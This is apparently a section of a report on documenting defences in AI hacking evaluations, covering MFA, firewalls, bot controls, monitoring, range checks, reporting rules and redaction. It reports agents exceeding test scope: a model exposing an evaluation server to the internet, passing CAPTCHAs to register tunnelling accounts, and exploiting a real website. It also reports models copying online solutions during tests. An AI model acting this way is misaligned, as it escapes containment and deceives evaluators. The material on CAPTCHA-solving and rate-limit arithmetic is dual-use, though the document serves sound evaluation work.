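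Suppose a simulated employee has a 10% chance of approving each unexpected push request, independently of the others. An attacker who can send 20 requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one approval. If the employee's chance of approving each request is 2%, the attacker's chance falls to 33%. If it stays at 10% but the system allows only five requests, the attacker's chance is 41%. Temoshok and colleagues recommend a reasonable limit on push requests, but a test could follow that advice and still produce very different results depending on the simulated employee's settings.

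Until there is good evidence of how closely simulated users behave like real employees, evaluators should report the approval rule or the observed rate of approvals, and preferably run the test with both careful and careless users. They should also disclose any change to the users' behaviour between or during runs.

### The minimum every report should give

A detail belongs in the minimum if leaving it out could change which organisations a reader thinks the result applies to. Details that matter only to someone rebuilding the test can go in a separate technical record. This division is an inference, not a NIST or NCSC rule.

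All six starting-access fields belong in the minimum. The exact tool versions, network addresses and full text of any documents are needed only for replication. The identity fields divide as follows.

| Field | Minimum | Useful only for replication |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Kind, fallback methods, and the accounts and login routes that require it | Product, version and code settings |
| Single sign-on | Systems covered, and whether the identity provider is in the cloud | Protocol and certificate settings |
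| Conditional access | What the rules check, and whether they block, prompt or alert | Full rules and risk scores |
| Lockout and passwords | Attempts allowed, minimum length, blocklist, and whether existing passwords comply | Hashing settings and the blocklist itself |
| Sessions | Maximum lifetime at the provider and the services, and whether a copied session works elsewhere | Cookie and token settings |
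| Administrator accounts | Whether they are separate, and whether rules keep them off ordinary computers | Full list of groups and permissions |
| Secrets in memory | Protection on or off, and whether privileged users logged in within the model's reach | System builds and detailed settings |
| Planted passwords | Number, type, and whether successful runs used them | Account names and locations |
| Simulated users | Whether they exist, what they can do, and how readily they approve or believe requests | Scripts, prompts, timetables and any AI model used |

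Evaluators may not know every setting, especially if another company built the range. They should write "unknown" for those settings instead of leaving them blank, because readers may disagree about whether a blank means the control was on or off.

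## What should a report say about perimeter and bot controls?

Identity controls matter only once an attacker can reach a login, which depends on the perimeter. Phrases such as "behind a firewall" and "with rate limiting" leave out the settings that determine how strong perimeter and bot controls are.

### Perimeter controls

| Field | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed services | Every service the starting host could reach, and whether the designers meant to expose it | The model got past a firewall to reach a service that was open all along |
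| Firewall and segmentation | The default rule, the zones, and the traffic allowed between them | "Segmented" zones had no contact with each other |
| Remote access | VPN or identity-aware access, any device check, and what a connected user can reach | A stolen login opened only one application |
| Web application firewall | Sites covered, rule set and its date, and whether it blocks or only logs | The firewall protected every website and blocked attacks |
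| Outbound filtering | What the target's machines could contact outside the company | The company's own rules would have let stolen data out, or would have stopped it |
| Patch date | Date of the latest updates, and any software left older on purpose | The model found new flaws in current software |

A firewall's default rule often matters more than the number of zones. A firewall that blocks everything no rule permits will stop connections that nobody thought about, while one that permits everything no rule forbids will let them through. A report could describe two networks as "segmented", each with four zones and 50 rules, even though their firewalls have opposite defaults.

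A VPN usually lets a user into part of the network, where they can reach other machines. Identity-aware access checks the user, and often the device, separately for each application. A stolen login therefore usually gives an attacker more access through a VPN, unless the VPN's rules tightly limit what each user can reach.

Companies often run a web application firewall's new rules in logging mode at first, to see whether they would block real customers, so an up-to-date firewall can still log attacks without blocking them. Models got past some of these firewalls in the tests described earlier, but those results are little evidence of how models would do against a firewall with different rules.

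The patch date matters because a range gets easier as it ages, even if nobody changes it. Suppose evaluators build a range in January and test one model on it in February and another in December. By December, researchers have disclosed more flaws in the range's software, and the second model's training data may describe them. If the second model scores higher, some of the gain could come from those disclosures rather than from greater hacking ability.

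"Outbound filtering" can mean two things. A company may stop its servers from contacting the internet, which makes it harder to steal data or control a hijacked machine from outside. Evaluators also restrict traffic leaving the whole range, to keep the model from harming anyone else. On an offline range, the evaluators' restriction blocks all internet traffic, so the test can't show whether the company's own rules would have blocked it.

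AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left internet access open in a July 2026 test so that agents could download tools. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol then made a server inside the evaluation environment reachable from the public internet, although the set-up did not work. A company with strict outbound rules might have blocked that connection. A report should therefore describe the target's rules and the evaluators' containment separately.

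### Bot controls

| Field | What to state | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Attempts allowed, the period, whether the count is per account, per address or for the whole site, and what happens at the limit | A limit on each address capped the total number of guesses |
| CAPTCHAs | Product and version, pages covered, who sees the puzzle, and attempts allowed | Every login required a CAPTCHA |
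| Device and IP checks | What the check looks at, its threshold, and what kind of address the model's traffic came from | The model evaded a check that had no reason to suspect it |
| Account creation | Who can register, what proof they need (email, phone or payment), and whether a person reviews it | The model could register on a site with stricter checks |

Offline ranges usually lack most of these controls for practical reasons. Many commercial products run partly on the supplier's servers, which an offline range can't contact. IP reputation is based on an address's past activity on the internet, and addresses in a simulated network have none. Account-creation checks need a service with public sign-up, but the typical range simulates a company's internal network. If the model starts inside that network, it may never encounter a public page.

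Without these controls, a test can't measure how well the model copes with them while guessing passwords, scanning large numbers of systems or creating fake accounts. The model may do all three freely on the range, but bot controls are designed to limit the speed and volume of such activity.

A model with a list of 10,000 likely passwords can try them all in under two minutes at 100 guesses a second. With a limit of 10 guesses a minute, it needs 16.7 hours. But if the site counts guesses separately for each IP address, an attacker with ten addresses needs only 1.7 hours. Rate limiting is on in both of the slower cases, so a report that mentions only that it was on does not distinguish them.

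Scanning is also hard to represent in a test range. A criminal may check thousands of companies for one known flaw, and some of those companies' perimeter defences will detect the scanning and block its source. A range with 20 machines belonging to one company has no other companies to scan, so it can't show how soon the source would be blocked.

Evaluators could add rate limits and some open-source bot controls to an offline range because these need no outside service. Reputation checks are harder to reproduce. Evaluators could invent reputations for addresses, but the test would then measure the model against the evaluators' assumptions.

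Tests of AI agents on the web have a similar gap. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Online-Mind2Web*, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, removed sites protected by CAPTCHAs, and that *VisualWebArena* hosts its own copies of sites. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore no evidence about whether agents can get past bot controls.

### How AI agents fare against bot controls

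*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The researchers built websites with different bot controls and sent 12 automated tools to complete a simple task on each, usually filling in a form. Three only fetch pages, three control a browser by script, and six are AI agents, which the researchers ran in 16 combinations of agent, model and set-up.

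| Control | Page fetchers that got through | Scripted browsers that got through | AI agent set-ups that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 16 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 16 |
| Anubis, which makes the browser do a calculation | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to CAPTCHAs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 14 of 16 |
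| Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 13 of 16 |

Three of the 16 set-ups passed every control, including combinations of controls. Two were OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with different Claude models. The third was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same extension with Claude Opus 4.5 failed the Prosopo CAPTCHA because it found the right place to click but didn't manage to click there.

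In the Cloudflare row, the AI agents got through, but so did the page fetchers, which openly identified themselves as automated. Fayolle and colleagues checked their logs and found the control correctly installed and running. It blocked only traffic from known data centres, and the visits had come from university addresses. The result therefore depended on where the traffic came from and is almost no evidence of the agents' skill.

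The agents also made ordinary visits, filling in one form at a time. An agent guessing thousands of passwords would be much easier for a rate limit or reputation check to detect. The experiment shows that some agents could get past the bot controls in early 2026, but not how long they could have kept up an attack.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also found that Cloudflare's bot detection did poorly, catching one of seven AI browsing agents. The researchers' own classifier caught all seven from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, but it had been trained on the same seven agents doing the same three tasks. A commercial product has to recognise agents it has never seen, and its customers lose business whenever it blocks a real person. The study is good evidence that these agents behaved differently from people, but weaker evidence that a website could rely on the difference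 for long.

CAPTCHAs vary just as much. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models from late 2025 solved 80–100% of puzzles of some existing kinds, but only single-digit percentages of newly designed ones. The researchers had filtered out new designs that models solved easily, which partly explains the low scores. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

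A puzzle's difficulty also depends on whether the website checks more than the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on puzzles such as aligning a slider or putting icons in order. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88% of the time on eight types of puzzle. When the test also required plausible mouse movements and a valid sequence of steps, its success rate fell to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored lower on answers alone, did best on the stricter test with 45%. The benchmark used its own rules for judging movements, so the drop may be a different size on commercial products.

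An attacker doesn't need a leading model to solve CAPTCHAs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, with nine billion parameters, on 20 types of CAPTCHA. Its success rate rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above the best of the three commercial models they tested. Two people averaged 94.1%. Much of the untrained model's trouble came from failing to press the submit button. A model that fails a CAPTCHA in a test may therefore need only better training or agent software to pass.

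A report should also include the number of attempts allowed, because it affects how often a bot gets through. Before a final round of training, the small model solved 70.5% of puzzles at the first attempt and 86% within five attempts at the same puzzle. If a website instead offered a new puzzle of a random type after each failure, the model would pass one within five attempts about 99.8% of the time. A limit of one or two attempts would keep out more bots but also more people.

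iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, from AISI's August 2026 post-mortem, that GPT-5.6 Sol passed four CAPTCHAs while registering accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services (tunnelling makes a private machine reachable from the internet). Listing a CAPTCHA among a range's defences is therefore no proof that it protected anything. A report needs to give the model's success rate against the CAPTCHA, or say that the model never encountered it.

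### Monitoring and response

A report should state each control's mode, who received its alerts, what the recipients could do, how quickly they acted and whether detection ended the run.

The term "human defenders" is too vague to be useful. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) better describes the people it compared with automated defenders. All five had experience of log analysis. They could see a single dashboard and respond only by choosing actions from a set list on a web form. Readers can tell from this that the participants had fewer options than a company's own security team, which could inspect a machine directly or telephone its user.

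A report should split response time into the time until someone notices and the time they then take to act. In AISI's July incident, the agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. "Contained within an hour" would be accurate, but would leave out as much as three days in which nobody had noticed. AISI attributes the delay to its reliance on general security monitoring, with no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

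That monitoring was the evaluators' own, not part of the simulated companies' defences. If evaluators can stop a run for safety reasons, they should list that ability separately, because a real victim would not have it.

When an attack is detected, evaluators can let the run continue, take away what the attacker has gained, or end the run. Suppose a model reaches its objective in eight of ten runs, but sets off a convincing alert beforehand in six of the eight. The score is 8 of 10 if runs continue and 2 of 10 if detection ends them. Neither figure is right for a company whose team takes an hour to respond. If the report gives the time of the first alert and the time the model reached its objective for each run, readers can work out how often such a team would have had a chance to intervene.

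The monitoring system can become a target. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test in which a badly configured monitoring system exposed passwords that the AI defender had just changed, and the attacker used them to take over the domain. Alias Robotics sells AI security products, but the episode reflects badly on its own defender, so there is little reason to doubt it. A report should say whether the model could reach the monitoring system and whether that system stored secrets in readable form.

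### Showing that the described defences were running

To show what the model faced, evaluators have to test the range itself, ideally just before the first run and again after the last.

Evaluators can begin with a reachability scan from the starting host, using the model's own address and user account, to list every service that answers. Any service missing from the intended list needs an explanation. An ordinary scan would probably have missed the router error in Zero Energy, because the router failed only when traffic carried a false internal address. Evaluators should also confirm that the router rejects such traffic.

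The scan should also cover routes out of the range. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular on a range that was supposed to be isolated. A configuration mistake connected the range to the internet, the invented target shared its name with a real domain, and the model exploited a real website. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, describes a similar report from Anthropic, in which the prompt called the environment an offline simulation although it had live internet access. One attempt to contact an outside address before each test would probably have exposed both mistakes.

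Siddik recommends that evaluators list all tools, credentials and outbound routes, test those routes before the run, keep network logs and transcripts, and name who can pause the test. He proposes this mainly to contain dangerous agents. Evaluators can use the same steps to establish which defences the model faced, so they need to do the work only once.

A scan can show that a service is reachable, but not whether a control in front of it works. To test the control, evaluators can send a known attack that it should block and an ordinary request that it should let through. The ordinary request is needed because a firewall that blocks everything would stop the attack but also make the company's website unusable.

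*Benchmarking Network Security Devices* (2023), a guide from the internet standards body IETF, already has testers of network equipment validate a device's security configuration before they measure its performance. But it tells them to disable features based on machine learning or behavioural analysis during the performance tests. Many bot controls depend on such features, so evaluators need another method for those controls.

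A simple bot can serve as the known attack and a human visitor as the ordinary request. Fayolle and colleagues included both, and found through their simple bots, which were page fetchers, that Cloudflare's settings were letting through even obvious bots. If they had tested only AI agents, readers might have thought the agents had beaten a control that was not acting on their traffic.

AI models can help with the checking too. In a short exercise, AISI used leading models and coding agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, and found some. Approaches that involved more human work gave clearer results, so an automated search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a range is correct.

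Even in a well-checked range, a service may crash during a test, a control may restart in a different mode, or the model may disable something. Evaluators should log each deviation with its time, the runs affected, how they found it, and whether it probably helped or hindered the model. The log should also cover mistakes outside the defences. In some of AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope, which changed the task it was attempting even though the defences stayed the same.

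Evaluators find some errors only after publication. iTnews reports that after the July incident AISI scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. Evaluators who find such an error should publish a dated correction in which they list the affected runs and state whether the result still stands. They should also keep the original version available.

If the model used an accidental gap in some runs, repeating the test with the gap closed is better than deleting those runs and recalculating the score from the rest. Deleting them can make the score too high or too low. A model that used the gap might also have got past a working control, and the remaining runs may be those in which it explored less thoroughly. Until the test is repeated, the correction can give the original count and the number of successes that used the gap.

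### A completed record

The record below describes an invented test of an invented company, Harrow Freight. The evaluators ran a model ten times, for up to 20 hours each, starting at 9 a.m., and it reached its objective in four runs. "Nothing to act on" marks a control that had no occasion to work during the test. This is version 2 of the record, corrected after publication.

| Part | Field | As run | Mode |
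|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Host | Evaluators' Linux machine outside the company, with standard testing tools, full user rights and no endpoint protection | – |
| | Reachable zones | None inside the company; three public services, listed under perimeter | – |
| | Credentials | None of any kind | – |
| | Documents | Company name and web address | – |
| | Internet access | Off | – |
| | Initial access | Measured | – |
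| Identity | MFA | Push approval with number matching for VPN and webmail; no fallback; not required for file servers or service accounts | Enforcing |
| | Single sign-on | VPN, webmail and staff wiki; provider on company premises | Enforcing |
| | Conditional access | None | Absent |
| | Lockout and passwords | Lockout after 10 failures per account, no limit across accounts; 12-character minimum and blocklist; staff passwords comply | Enforcing |
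| | Sessions | 12 hours at the provider, 8 at each service; a copied session works on another machine | Enforcing |
| | Administrator accounts | Separate; rules keep them off office computers | Enforcing |
| | Secrets in memory | Protected on office computers but not on two servers; an administrator had logged in to one of these | Enforcing on office computers, absent on two servers |
| | Planted passwords | Two weak service-account passwords; three of the four successful runs used one | – |
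| | Simulated users | 12 scripted employees who approve 2% of unexpected login requests | – |
| Perimeter | Exposed services | Customer website, VPN login and webmail login, all intended | – |
| | Firewall and segmentation | Blocks traffic unless a rule permits it; office, server and management zones; office computers can reach file, email and wiki servers only | Enforcing |
| | Remote access | VPN; connected users reach the whole office zone; no device check | Enforcing |
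| | Web application firewall | Customer website only; supplier's standard rules, updated a week before run 1 | Enforcing, except in run 4 |
| | Outbound filtering | Servers cannot contact outside machines; office computers can | Enforcing on servers, absent on office computers |
| | Patch date | 30 days before run 1; website software deliberately two years old | – |
| Bot controls | Rate limits | VPN login: 10 attempts a minute per address; webmail and website: none | Enforcing on VPN, absent elsewhere |
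| | CAPTCHAs | None | Absent |
| | Device and IP checks | None | Absent |
| | Account creation | No public registration page | Nothing to act on |
| Response | Endpoint protection | Blocks known malware; flags unusual behaviour | Enforcing for malware, alert-only for behaviour |
| | Who responds | One analyst with four years' experience, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.; can isolate machines and disable accounts | Active for the first 8 hours of each run |
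| | Speed | Median of 3 hours from start to first alert, then 25 minutes to first action | – |
| | After detection | Run continues | – |
| | Monitoring system | Model could not reach it; logs contain no passwords | – |
| Checks | Before and after each run | Scan from the starting host, including false inside addresses and outbound routes; one request to block and one to allow for each enforcing perimeter control; rate limit tested on VPN only | – |
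| Deviations | Run 4 | Web application firewall restarted in alert-only mode, which probably helped the model; found by the check after the run. Run 4 succeeded and a repeat with the firewall enforcing failed. The count of four includes run 4 and leaves out the repeat | – |
| | All runs | Version 1 listed a rate limit on webmail that was not running; found 12 days after publication. Logs show no password guessing on webmail in the successful runs, so the count stands | – |

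## What do reporting standards require, and how much detail is safe to publish?

None of the main rules for reporting AI tests clearly requires a record as full as the one for Harrow Freight. Some cover other kinds of test or require only a summary, and the most demanding requires the details to go to a regulator instead of the public. We assess each rule by whether a compliant report would have to state which defences were running.

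### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the parts of system cards that describe tests for dangerous capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: threat relevance; test construction, grading and scoring; model elicitation (getting the model to perform at its best); model performance; baseline performance, usually that of human experts; and interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The checklist covers only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

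Version 1 is for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues write that extending it to fields such as cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", but no cybersecurity version appears to have followed. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* still described the current version as being for chemistry and biology.

Five of the criteria come closest to covering the target's defences. The table shows what each would reveal if a developer applied it unchanged to a hacking test.

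| Subject of the criterion | What the report has to contain | What readers would learn about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to threat relevance | For full credit, any major limitation, such as a gap between the measured and real-world capability | Probably that nobody was defending the network, but not which controls were on |
| Departures from a benchmark's method | For full credit, any change to the outside designer's recommended method | A control that the developer switched on or off, but not the designer's own settings |
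| Active mitigations | The safeguards on the model during the test | Nothing |
| Elicitation | For AI agents, at least a high-level description of the tools and the "execution environment" | Possibly the main controls, depending on how the developer reads the phrase |
| Alternative conditions | Results of major variations, or a statement that there were none | The effect of a control, if the developer ran the test with and without it |

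"Execution environment" is the most promising phrase, but a developer could satisfy it with "a Linux container without internet access". That describes where the model's commands ran and how the evaluators contained them, but not the network under attack.

The criterion on departures has a different gap, because the main *ExploitGym* runs had the programs' standard protections off. A developer that copied this set-up would have no departure to report, while one that switched the protections on would have to disclose the change. Readers who did not know the benchmark's defaults would therefore learn about the defences only when they were on and the test was harder than usual.

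Under another STREAM rule, McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers should find the evidence in one place. This rule would help with reporting the target's defences, but only once a criterion covers them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, for example, does not state whether *ExploitGym*'s protections were on, and with such a criterion the benchmark's own paper would not make up for the omission.

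Such a criterion could follow STREAM's format, which separates a minimum from what earns full credit. The minimum could be to state the starting position, the categories of control with the mode of each, and whether anyone was defending. This would fit McCaslin and colleagues' aim of writing criteria that developers could often answer in a few sentences. For full credit, the report could also give the settings that affect which organisations the result applies to, and state which controls the successful runs encountered. Agreeing on which settings matter would be harder, because STREAM was written for tests such as multiple-choice questions about microbiology, which have no firewall rules to describe.

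### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, comes closest to requiring the information. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

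Every signatory to the Code must assess four specified risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. It must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results and descriptions of the tasks, the scoring and how the tests were conducted. It must also explain how scores compare across evaluation settings, which would cover a comparison between runs with and without MFA if the developer had made one.

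The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In a hacking test, these could be logs of whole runs. The logs could show an expert that a login required a second factor or that a firewall dropped the model's traffic. They would be less useful for identifying missing controls, because a log does not list obstacles the model never met.

The Code also requires tests to have external validity, meaning that the results are a suitable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. According to its glossary, a developer may show this by documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". A network without MFA or defenders differs from many real ones. However, the glossary gives such documentation only as an example, so a signatory could argue that it had shown validity in another way. A compliant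 report would probably describe the main defences, but the Code does not list which ones it must cover.

The Code does list controls for the developers' own networks. To protect unreleased models from theft, signatories should have MFA, strong passwords, regular software updates, endpoint detection on all networks and devices, and a security team that responds to alerts, or alternatives that achieve the same goals. A future version of the Code could apply much the same list to the networks that models attack in tests.

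Even a complete Model Report may not help a company judge its own exposure. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, published only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

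The Code's rules on corrections are stronger. A signatory must update the Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of a test. If a developer had relied on the Zero Energy result as evidence that its model could break in from outside, the discovery of the router error might well have required an update. The update must include a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why, and it must reach the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

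### Rules and guidance in the United States and elsewhere

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers of frontier models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which they can do in a system card. "The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten runs" could be an adequate summary of a result, even though it doesn't mention the company's defences.

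Many hacking tests may not fall under the requirement. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language guide, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime the model commits autonomously, or loss of control over the model. The law might therefore not cover a test of how much a model helps a human hacker break into a small company.

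California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed its model had defeated MFA when MFA was off would be taking a legal risk. It would be much harder to show that a developer had misled anyone by not mentioning MFA.

The law's rules on redaction are a more useful example for evaluators. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety, its own cybersecurity or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, so readers can tell that something is missing. It must also keep the full version for five years. But the law requires only a summary, so a developer can presumably leave the defences out from the start and have no redaction to explain.

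New York's RAISE Act probably has the same gap, because amendments replaced much of its text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). From 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, though most of the duties will fall on the largest developers (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). One difference is that New York's financial regulator has broad authority to make rules under the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it might be able to require more detail about tests without a new law.

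NIST has more technical guidance, though it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results for both language models and AI agents. The draft applies only to automated benchmarks, so it would fit *ExploitBench* better than a long exercise against human defenders. In August, NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of any kind of AI. Whether they recorded a target's defences would therefore depend on what they wanted to learn.

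The AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, excludes tests of AI agents from its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), partly because they raise extra questions such as how to configure the sandbox. For those tests, the document refers readers to AI 800-2 and to a protocol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A full description of the sandbox could still leave out whether the simulated company had a firewall.

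*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the same network by the Canadian government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, is broader. It recommends that evaluators state the context a test represents, describe the configuration of the system under test, and give readers enough information to judge how widely the results apply. An evaluator who took this advice seriously would have to describe the target's main defences. But "the system under test" normally means the AI model, so an evaluator who used the advice as a checklist could record the model's version and settings in full without describing the computer network the model attacked.

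### Older conventions in security testing

Security testers have dealt with similar questions for longer. NIST's guide to security testing, SP 800-115 (2008), includes a template for the agreement between a tester and a client, with sections for the test's scope, assumptions and limitations. The guide also distinguishes tests that start outside the network from those that start inside, and tests that the security staff know about from those they don't. Readers of a report that followed these conventions would at least know whether the attack included initial access and whether it tested the staff's response.

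Penetration testers normally write for the client, who already knows which firewall it owns and needs the details to fix the problems, and most of their reports stay confidential. Their reporting convention is therefore a good guide to what a full technical record should contain, but not to how much of it should be published.

Tests of security products are closer to public AI evaluations, because customers use the results to compare products. Under a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, testers notify vendors and describe their method and test environment in a plan before they begin. The US non-profit MITRE runs ATT&CK Evaluations, which test commercial security products by imitating the attacks of known hacking groups. MITRE publishes descriptions of the test environment and of how each vendor configured its product.

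MITRE also tests detection and blocking separately. In its detection tests, vendors have had to turn blocking off so that testers could carry out the whole attack and see which steps the product noticed. Other tests measure whether products stop an attack. Readers of an AI test also need this distinction between alert-only and enforcing defences.

Configuration gets more attention in tests of security products because the product is what the customer is buying. A vendor would complain if its product did badly with an important feature switched off. In an AI test, the security product is part of the test environment, and its vendor may not know the test took place. The AI developer has less reason to correct the record if missing defences made its model look more capable.

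### Reasons for withholding details

The best reason for secrecy is that a test may uncover flaws that real attackers could use. Irregular left technical details out of its account of GPT-6 Astra because some of the flaws might still be present in systems in use. For a similar reason, OpenAI did not name the software in Sandbox Bench. Naming a product and version can show attackers where to look, even if the report doesn't explain the attack.

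Describing a control can sometimes help attackers. Irregular reports that Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database, that the flaw was present in the latest release at the time, and that an attacker would need network access to the server. It does not say whether the attacker would also need a database account, which is important for readers assessing identity controls. But few open-source databases are widely used, and attackers who learned that no account was needed could focus on the small part of each program that runs before login. Irregular had good reason to leave this detail out until a fix was available.

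The same article's note about the disabled browser sandbox was much safer to publish, because it gave attackers almost nothing beyond what Irregular had already written about the flaw. Evaluators should therefore consider what each detail would add to what is already public. A general rule that configurations are sensitive would have kept both details secret.

A simulated company such as Harrow Freight needs less secrecy than a real product. Publishing that its VPN required push approval, or that its employees approved 2% of unexpected requests, exposes no real network. Secrecy matters more if the range copies the layout of a real agency, or if the model gets through the current version of a commercial firewall. In the firewall case, the report can still state that the firewall was enforcing its rules and that the model got past it, without naming the supplier.

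Evaluators also worry that published details will spoil later tests. NIST calls it solution contamination when a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. NIST staff checked the logs of 11 models on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded another person's write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag from it.

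These cases are few, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be better at finding such pages, but cutting off internet access prevents a model from looking up an answer during a test. The remaining danger is that the model learned the answer in training, as happened when Astra recalled an old flaw during *ExploitBench*.

In all these cases, the models benefited from solutions or known flaws. A list of controls and their modes reveals much less, though it can still provide hints. AISI disclosed that Credential Guard was off in Zero Energy, and a later model that had read this might begin by looking for passwords in memory. A human attacker would probably try the same thing early, so the hint may save the model some time without providing a route. Evaluators who reuse a range can change some of its settings, but this makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

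Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends keeping part of a benchmark private, and argues that contamination falls substantially only when a large proportion is withheld. This is sound advice for tasks and answers, but a less persuasive reason to withhold a description of the defences, because readers need that description to interpret the scores, including those on the private part.

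The opposing argument, from McCaslin and colleagues, is that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little. A report that gives a hacking score but doesn't describe the defences can cause either error, depending on whether the reader assumes the target was well defended or unprotected.

Other researchers also treat the test conditions as essential. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) holds that a test's design, scoring and difficulty must be clear, and ideally open to inspection, if the test is to inform decisions about risk. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide to research methods, recommends describing the environment "as precisely as a testbed paper would". It states with moderate confidence that a defensible claim about AI agents in security needs such a description. These are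 judgements about good method, not backed by an experiment measuring how often readers misinterpret results when the information is missing.

Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a weak test. A developer could cite security to avoid revealing that the network had no working defences, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. California's requirement to describe and justify redactions is therefore worth copying in voluntary reports. If a developer explains that it withheld the name of a firewall because the supplier has not yet fixed the flaw, readers can follow that up.

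### Three levels of disclosure

Evaluators can publish more than a score without publishing everything. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluators, and the developers or owners who need to fix a problem. Evaluators can combine this with delayed release by publishing the controls and their modes immediately, giving the full configuration to trusted bodies, and releasing more once suppliers have fixed the flaws.

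The table applies this approach to Harrow Freight, assuming that the model got past the web application firewall through a new flaw in the product.

| Subject | Public at release | Restricted annex | Public after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Covered the customer website only; enforcing except in run 4 | Supplier, version, and the requests that got through | Supplier, version and a description of the flaw |
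| MFA on the VPN | Push approval with number matching, no fallback, enforcing | Product and full settings | Product name, with the supplier told in advance |
| Planted passwords | Two weak service-account passwords; three successful runs used one | Account names, locations and passwords | Nothing more until the evaluators retire the range |
| Run logs | Times of the first alert and of reaching the objective | Complete logs | Logs without details that would reveal a reusable route |

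The public level adds little work for evaluators, since they need to know which controls were on to interpret their own results. But someone has to review each detail for hazards, ideally a person who did not run the test and is less likely to overlook what the details reveal. If a report states that a range had no MFA and no defenders, journalists and rivals may also call the test unrealistic, so some evaluators may prefer vaguer wording. In some cases, like the database flaw, even a broad description of a control will have to wait.

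The annex takes more work, because evaluators have to decide who may read it, check those people and send it securely. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want an annex with working attacks on unpatched software, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But if only one government institute receives it, the public depends on that institute having the time and skill to find mistakes. Evaluators could reduce the danger of a leak by giving most recipients the configuration without the attacks.

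The public also has to trust that the annex exists and supports the published account. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers who withhold sensitive details share them with an independent third party, whose statement appears in the report. A statement such as "we received the full configuration" is much weaker than "we compared the full configuration with the public description and found no discrepancies". The third party should also disclose any payment from the developer, since an evaluator that depends on the developer for work has a reason to avoid a dispute.

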